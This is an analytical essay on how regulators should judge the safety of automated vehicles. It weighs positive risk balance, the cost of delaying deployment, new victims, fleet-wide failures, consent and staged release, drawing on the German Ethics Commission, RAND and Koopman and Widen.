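NHTSA wants to set minimum requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the agency would first ask the public and industry for comments to help identify "behavioral competencies" and tests to measure them. The agency hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Its head, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to "know with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. The UN texts, by contrast, rely mainly on safety cases and audits.

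Morrison has also told companies to keep their cars from obstructing emergency crews, who cannot spare people to move the vehicles. At the same time, NHTSA is removing requirements written for human drivers and has proposed no longer requiring a brake pedal in driverless vehicles.

Fixed tests would suit many of the problems in Waymo's record. An inspector can park a school bus with its lights flashing, close a lane with cones or have an officer give hand signals, then check what the car does. If such tests had existed, they might have exposed several of these problems before the public did. However, the school bus problem arrived with a software update, so a car that passed in July 2025 could have failed in September. The tests would therefore have to be repeated for every significant software release.

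A list of competencies based on past incidents would also omit incidents that people don't report. It would probably include school buses long before it included a pickup hanging sideways from a tow truck.

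## Positive risk balance and the arguments over accepting unseen situations

Waymo's robotaxis injure far fewer people per mile than human drivers do, yet they keep making mistakes that few licensed drivers would make. Whether the lower injury rate makes those mistakes acceptable is both a moral and a technical question. The best-known answer comes from a German government commission that first met in September 2016. Its 14 members included philosophers, lawyers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and managers from Daimler and Volkswagen. Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of Germany's constitutional court, chaired it.

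### The German commission's argument

Rule 2 of the Ethics Commission's *Automated and Connected Driving* (2017) makes licensing conditional on "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". This condition is now called positive risk balance. Under Rule 3, "technologically unavoidable residual risks" are no obstacle if the balance is fundamentally positive.

Applied to unseen situations, the two rules give this argument:

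1. Automated driving promises to cause less harm overall than human driving.
2. If it does, a residual risk that technology cannot avoid is no reason to keep it off the road.
3. No technology can rule out unseen situations or guarantee a safe response to all of them.
4. The risk from unseen situations is therefore no reason to keep automated driving off the road.

Suppose human drivers injure 100 people per 100 million kilometres, and an automated driving system (ADS) injures 60 over the same distance, 40 in situations its developers had tested and 20 in situations they had never thought of. Because the system injures fewer people overall, a regulator could license it without knowing what the untested situations were.

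The second rule states a necessary condition, so a system that meets it may still be unacceptable for other reasons. The third rule excuses only unavoidable risks, and driving past a stopped school bus can hardly be called unavoidable. The commission also wanted cars to drive defensively and manufacturers to keep observing and improving their systems after delivery.

The idea has spread beyond Germany. *State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) reports that positive risk balance was gaining attention alongside older criteria such as ALARP and GAMAB, and that ISO was drawing on the commission's recommendations for its ADS standard.

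### Perfection, human drivers and field experience

A regulator who required proof that no unseen situations remained could never approve a car for an open street, so the requirement would amount to a ban. This is a sound argument against requiring zero risk, and even prominent critics of the industry accept it. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, writes that automated cars need not be perfect or free of crashes. But a ban is a coherent policy if the benefits of automated driving are small, so the argument needs evidence that it is worth having.

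Defenders also point out that human drivers often meet new situations, and that licensing tests don't cover rare ones such as escaped cattle. Slotkin sees a double standard. Stranded robotaxis made the local news on the day of the San Francisco power cut, while about 115 Americans die on an average day in crashes with human drivers.

The comparison with human drivers is fair for total harm, but it is a weaker defence of particular mistakes, because people often cope well with things they have never seen. Koopman imagines a robotaxi hitting a child on a sled in a crosswalk because its training data contained no sleds. A human driver who had never seen a sled there would still stop.

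Society's tolerance of inexperienced human drivers does not transfer easily to automated vehicles either. Koopman observes that 18-year-olds are a small share of drivers and mature within a few years, while other drivers compensate for their mistakes. If every car in a city drove like an average 18-year-old, the roads could become more dangerous.

The last of these arguments is that developers find the situations they failed to imagine by driving on real roads. This is true, but a car with a human supervisor meets the same situations as one without, so the argument supports supervised road testing more clearly than driverless service. Supervision is expensive, though, and it failed in Tempe. If the distribution of unfamiliar situations has a heavy tail, each discovery may also remove only a little of the risk.

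### The cost of delay

The most influential argument for early acceptance is that waiting leads to more deaths. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of the RAND Corporation built a model to estimate how many. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares allowing automated cars once they are 10 per cent safer than the average human driver with waiting for a larger improvement. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* gives the stricter thresholds as 75 and 90 per cent.

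RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios:

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year of introduction | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at introduction | 10 per cent better than human drivers | Nearly perfect |
| Later improvement | About 90 per cent better by 2035 | Little left to gain |
| Time to reach 80 per cent of miles | 40 years | 30 years |
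| Lives saved in the US by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

The difference is 520,000 lives. Early introduction saved more lives in the short term in most scenarios and in the long term in all of them.

These figures depend on the user's assumptions and are not forecasts. Kalra and Groves (2017), in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)*, explain that the user, not the model, sets how fast people adopt automated cars and how fast the cars improve. The user also supplies assumptions about conventional cars, total travel and whether owners can upgrade their vehicles.

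The number of lives lost by waiting depends mainly on whether early sales bring forward the time when automated cars are both common and much safer. For a simpler calculation than RAND's, take 40,000 road deaths a year. If automated cars drive 5 per cent of the miles and are 10 per cent safer, they save 200 lives a year. If they drive 80 per cent of the miles and are 90 per cent safer, they save 28,800. RAND assumes that early sales do bring that second stage closer, because learning systems improve with experience on varied roads.

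Waymo reached its low injury rate with a company-owned fleet in selected cities, which suggests that developers can improve a system a great deal without selling a barely adequate version to everyone.

Streetsblog USA's *The false trolley problem at the heart of the autonomous vehicle debate* (2025) argues that accepting driverless cars and accepting today's road deaths are not the only options, because there are other ways to save lives. Slotkin, who favours driverless cars, notes that Helsinki went a year without a road death after decades of gradually lowering speed limits.

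Kalra does not advocate release at the lowest threshold. A backlash after one bad crash could halt the industry, and she told RAND that the right answer is "probably somewhere in between". RAND disclosed that her husband was president of the self-driving company Nuro when the report appeared, and said this did not influence it.

### New victims and negligent acts

An average does not show who gets hurt or how. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine that road deaths fall by half but everyone harmed is a child getting on or off a school bus. They do not expect this to happen, but use the example to argue that most people would reject some outcomes despite a positive risk balance.

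Their second concern is negligence. If a robotaxi runs a red light and kills a pedestrian, the fleet's good record is no defence, just as saving a thousand patients does not excuse a surgeon for driving drunk. Koopman and Widen want the law to judge the computer's driving as it would a person's and to hold the manufacturer responsible.

The average can also mislead about what automation contributes. Suppose ordinary cars, many of them old, have 10 fatal crashes over a given distance. Over the same distance, new cars with automatic emergency braking have 7 when people drive them and 9 when the computer does. The risk balance is positive because 9 is less than 10, but switching on the computer makes the new car more dangerous. Koopman and Widen call this a risk subsidy. Even if automated cars are 20 per cent safer per mile, deaths rise by 4 per cent if people travel 30 per cent more miles in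 them.

Defenders of positive risk balance can reply that these are reasons to calculate the balance properly, for each group and against comparable cars. They can add that licensing and liability are separate, so a regulator can allow a fleet that saves lives while a court holds its owner liable when one of its cars runs a red light. This answers much of the complaint about negligence if the company must also correct the behaviour.

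The complaint about new victims is harder to answer, but airbags offer a precedent for quickly changing a design that harms a new group while keeping its benefit. Slotkin recounts that first-generation airbags inflated so forcefully that they killed some people in minor crashes, most often children and small adults. Regulators kept airbags but let manufacturers reduce the force, and the new designs had reached most cars by 1998.

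Analysts also face a limit on how finely they can divide the victims. If they compare 100 groups whose risk has not changed, using a test with a 5 per cent false alarm rate, about five will appear worse off by chance. Regulators therefore need to choose the groups in advance.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical country of 10 million people, 200,000 use wheelchairs, and automated cars have replaced all human drivers. The cars drive better than humans did in almost every way, but their training data contained few wheelchair users, and they often misjudge how wheelchairs move.

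| | Deaths a year with human drivers | Deaths a year with automated cars | Change in each person's annual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheelchair users | 20 | 50 | From 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 4,000 |
| Everyone else | 980 | 550 | From 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 17,800 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | From 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 16,700 |

Someone who looks only at total deaths will accept the cars, because 400 fewer people die each year. Those who follow Kalra and Groves will add that repairs take time. If the manufacturer delays release by six months to correct the software, the delay will prevent 15 deaths among wheelchair users but lead to 215 more deaths among other people.

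Koopman and Widen would refuse release until the manufacturer had removed the transfer of risk. So would a developer who knew about the problem and followed ISO 21448's rule on specific road users.

The German Ethics Commission's position is less clear. The cars pass its test of overall harm, but its fifth rule calls for "as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users". In discussing how to program cars for unavoidable crashes, the commission also wrote that reducing the number of victims could be justified if it lowered the risk to every road user "in equal measure". The cars would fail that condition if it also applied to licensing, because one group's risk more than doubles.

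In practice, the cars may be able to slow down near any moving object they cannot classify with confidence, which might protect wheelchair users but make journeys longer. Both camps should prefer this to releasing the cars as they are or waiting six months. They conflict only when no such restriction works, and in that case refusing release is easier to defend if the repair is quick.

### One error in every car

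The cars in a fleet share software, so many of them can crash severely at once. Koopman and Widen mention power cuts, overloaded mobile networks and botched software updates as possible causes.

Positive risk balance does not account for whether deaths happen one at a time or all together. Suppose one fleet kills about 10 people every year in unrelated crashes. Another normally kills nobody, but has a 1 per cent chance each year of a failure that kills 1,000. Both kill an average of 10 a year. The second fleet has a 95 per cent chance of going five years without a death, so it will probably have the better record until the failure happens.

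The usual reply is that corrections also apply to the whole fleet. Once engineers understand a mistake, they can remove it from every car within weeks, which nobody can do with human drivers. They can also install an update in 1 per cent of the cars first and wait before installing it in the rest.

This works well against faulty updates, because staged installation makes their effects appear gradually. It works less well against an unfamiliar event that reaches the whole fleet at once, such as an earthquake. Different software from several manufacturers would limit the damage, unless it had all been trained on similar data.

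### Risk without consent

A robotaxi exposes pedestrians to risk they did not choose, whereas its passengers chose to ride. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (2020) gives the example of a car driving between a large truck and a small car. To minimise total harm, it moves closer to the small car, because a collision with that car would probably be less severe. This increases the risk to the people in the small car without their consent.

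The paper draws on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, who distinguishes the people exposed to a risk, those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. These roles overlap for a private driver but are largely separate for a robotaxi, where pedestrians are exposed, passengers and the company benefit, and the company decides where to drive. According to Koopman and Widen's paper on redefining safety, 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by San Francisco's fire department took place in or near the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district.

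Pedestrians never consented individually to human drivers either, and if their consent were necessary, all driving would have to stop. Governments set speed limits on everyone's behalf, and each limit implies a judgement about how much risk to accept for the sake of mobility.

The German commission offers a better reply by comparing automated driving with vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, but nobody knows beforehand who they will be, and it lowers everyone's overall risk. Each person therefore has reason to agree to it in advance.

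But this reply requires everyone's risk to fall. It fails for the wheelchair users in the worked example, and it also fails if current road users face a higher risk so that developers can learn to protect future ones. The objection from consent is therefore strongest when release makes some identifiable people worse off.

### Risk that nobody can measure

Another objection is based on the standards' own requirement that a manufacturer show the residual risk is acceptable. Nobody can estimate how often an unimagined situation will occur, so the manufacturer cannot show that the risk from such situations is acceptable.

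The reply is that a fleet's total injury rate sets an upper limit on the injuries from unseen situations, because the total includes every injury, whatever its cause. If a fleet injures 60 people per 100 million kilometres, unseen situations account for at most 60 of those injuries, even if investigators never identify any of the situations.

That reply works only after the cars have driven a long way, and death rates take the longest to measure. Koopman and Widen put the British rate at about one death per 192 million miles. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the cars match that rate would take about 575 million miles without a death.

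Before release, there is no such record. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) points out that even once people agree on a definition of positive risk balance, someone still has to decide in advance whether a car will achieve it. Koopman and Widen recommend following the industry's safety standards, which American law does not require, as one source of confidence. A passage in *AI vs. Human Drivers*, on Schneier on Security, argues that some uncertainty may always remain, so regulations should adapt as evidence arrives.

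The objection defeats any claim to have proved a car safe before release, but it does not rule out a limited release in which the possible harm is small and permission to keep operating depends on the results.

### "Unforeseen" as an excuse

If regulators accept harm from unseen situations, companies have a reason to attribute every embarrassing crash to one. A company that does less to look for such situations in advance can truthfully call more of them unforeseen. Uber's operators regularly encountered people crossing outside crosswalks, yet its software did not properly account for them.

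Companies can fairly answer that almost anything looks foreseeable in hindsight, because an investigator examining a crash has one sequence of events to consider, while the developers had millions.

Investigators can settle many of these disputes by checking whether the company's drivers, another company or the police had reported something similar before the crash. The German commission advised passing relevant scenarios to a central catalogue at a neutral body. With dated entries, manufacturers could not call a situation unforeseen if it was already listed when they released the software.

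A catalogue of recorded situations does not establish whether developers should have anticipated one that nobody had recorded. It seems reasonable to require the manufacturer to show how it searched for such situations, since only the manufacturer has that evidence. Regulators face a similar problem when they decide what was reasonably foreseeable in law.

### Intermediate rules

Most practical proposals fall between refusing automated cars and accepting any car with a positive risk balance.

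A regulator can narrow the operational design domain (ODD). An article in Scientific American proposes that developers ensure their systems cannot operate where they have not been shown to behave safely. A narrower ODD reduces the number of unfamiliar situations, but closed motorway lanes and floods can occur within almost any ODD. It can also make positive risk balance harder to achieve, because a car confined to the safest roads has to be safer than human drivers are on those roads. Koopman and Widen report that death rates per mile in Pennsylvania differ by a factor of about five between the safest and most dangerous types of road.

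Staged release limits the number of cars until their performance justifies adding more. American exemptions from vehicle safety standards offer a model. RAND described a limit of 2,500 vehicles per exemption per year and proposals to raise it, either immediately to 100,000 or gradually, starting at 25,000.

The regulator should set a stopping rule for each stage of a release in advance. Suppose human drivers would have six injury crashes on average over the first 2 million miles, and the release stops at the fleet's fourth injury crash. A fleet as dangerous as human drivers then has an 85 per cent chance of being stopped, and a fleet five times as safe has a 3 per cent chance. The same rule would be useless for deaths, because human drivers cause so few over that distance. Counting injury crashes would also miss a rare failure that affects the whole fleet.

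Capping the risk to each group of road users would prevent the outcome in the worked example. Koopman and Widen report that the European Commission expert group's *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2020) recommends that no category of road user should face a higher risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The document also suggests that cars adapt their behaviour to reduce existing inequalities in risk.

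For small groups, a regulator cannot use crash statistics to enforce such a cap early on. If the cars in the worked example drove only 1 per cent of the country's miles, they would kill one wheelchair user every two years on average. They would have a 61 per cent chance of killing none in the first year, compared with 82 per cent for human drivers over the same distance. The regulator would need tests with wheelchair users in staged or simulated scenes, and records of near misses.

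Engineers can also program a limit on the risk the car accepts. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) sets a maximum acceptable risk for each path, and the car may exceed this limit only if it has no other option. The method assumes that the car estimates risk reliably, but a car that mistakes a person for a plastic bag will calculate a low risk and keep driving.

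The most demanding rule would accept unseen situations only where the car detects that they are unfamiliar and responds safely. Let u be the rate of unseen situations, d the share that the car detects, h the chance of harm if it does not detect one, and f the chance that the precautionary response itself causes harm. The rate of harm is:

u × [(1 − d) × h + d × f]

Suppose a car meets an unseen situation every 10,000 kilometres, detects 95 per cent of them, and makes a precautionary stop each time it detects one. One in 50 undetected situations causes harm, as does one in 1,000 precautionary stops. Harmful events then occur once every 5.1 million kilometres, compared with once every 500,000 without detection, a tenfold improvement. Almost half of the remaining harmful events come from the precautionary stops.

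Under a strict reading, the rule would forbid even this car, because the car still fails to detect 5 per cent of unseen situations. The demand to eliminate unseen situations would become a demand to eliminate undetected ones. Koopman and Widen consider recognising a system's limits even harder than stopping safely.

The rule also overemphasizes detection, since a car can brake for a solid object without noticing that it is unfamiliar. A better rule would require a safe response, tested on objects the manufacturer did not choose, and would treat detection as one way to achieve it.

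Koopman would rather have a car meet every one of a set of minimum requirements than achieve a single overall score, in which a good result for passengers can compensate for a bad one for pedestrians. His list includes positive risk balance, no substantial transfer of risk, defensive driving and obedience to traffic rules. Once a car meets every requirement, he sees no reason to hold it back for further improvement. However, each added requirement can delay a car that would have saved lives.

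### Whether, how much and who decides

Much of the debate stays unresolved because people answer different questions. For example, a company might respond to complaints about how its vehicles behave around school buses by saying that no system is perfect. That explains why some risk must remain, which few critics deny, but it does not show that this risk is small enough or that the company should be the one to judge.

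There is wide agreement that cars may drive on open roads even if some unseen situations remain. The German commission, Kalra and Groves, and Koopman all accept this.

Estimates of how much risk is acceptable differ widely. Kalra and Groves considered releasing cars that are 10 per cent safer than human drivers. Koopman and Widen cite a 2018 survey in which people considered cars tolerable if they were four to five times as safe as human drivers, and broadly acceptable if they were a hundred times as safe. If all American cars met these levels, annual road deaths would fall from 40,000 to 36,000, to between 8,000 and 10,000, and to 400, respectively. Nolte and colleagues find in their review of regulation that UN and EU rules use human driving as the baseline but leave it unclear how to account for anything beyond net accident statistics.

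The least settled question is who decides what risk is acceptable. ISO's definition of unreasonable risk leaves this open. Under UL 4600, the manufacturer's safety case largely defines what counts as safe. The German commission made the state responsible for licensing and monitoring, and the proposal in Scientific American would have regulators approve each safety case before release.

One of Hansson's questions is whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure to risk. A robotaxi company does, which is a good reason for a public authority to decide how much risk is acceptable and which groups to protect, and for the company to supply the evidence. The authority should first hear from people such as wheelchair users and road workers. It has its own biases, since it may be held responsible for a crash it allowed but rarely for deaths that earlier deployment would have prevented.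 It should therefore publish its estimates of the crashes it expects from allowing deployment and the deaths it expects from delay.
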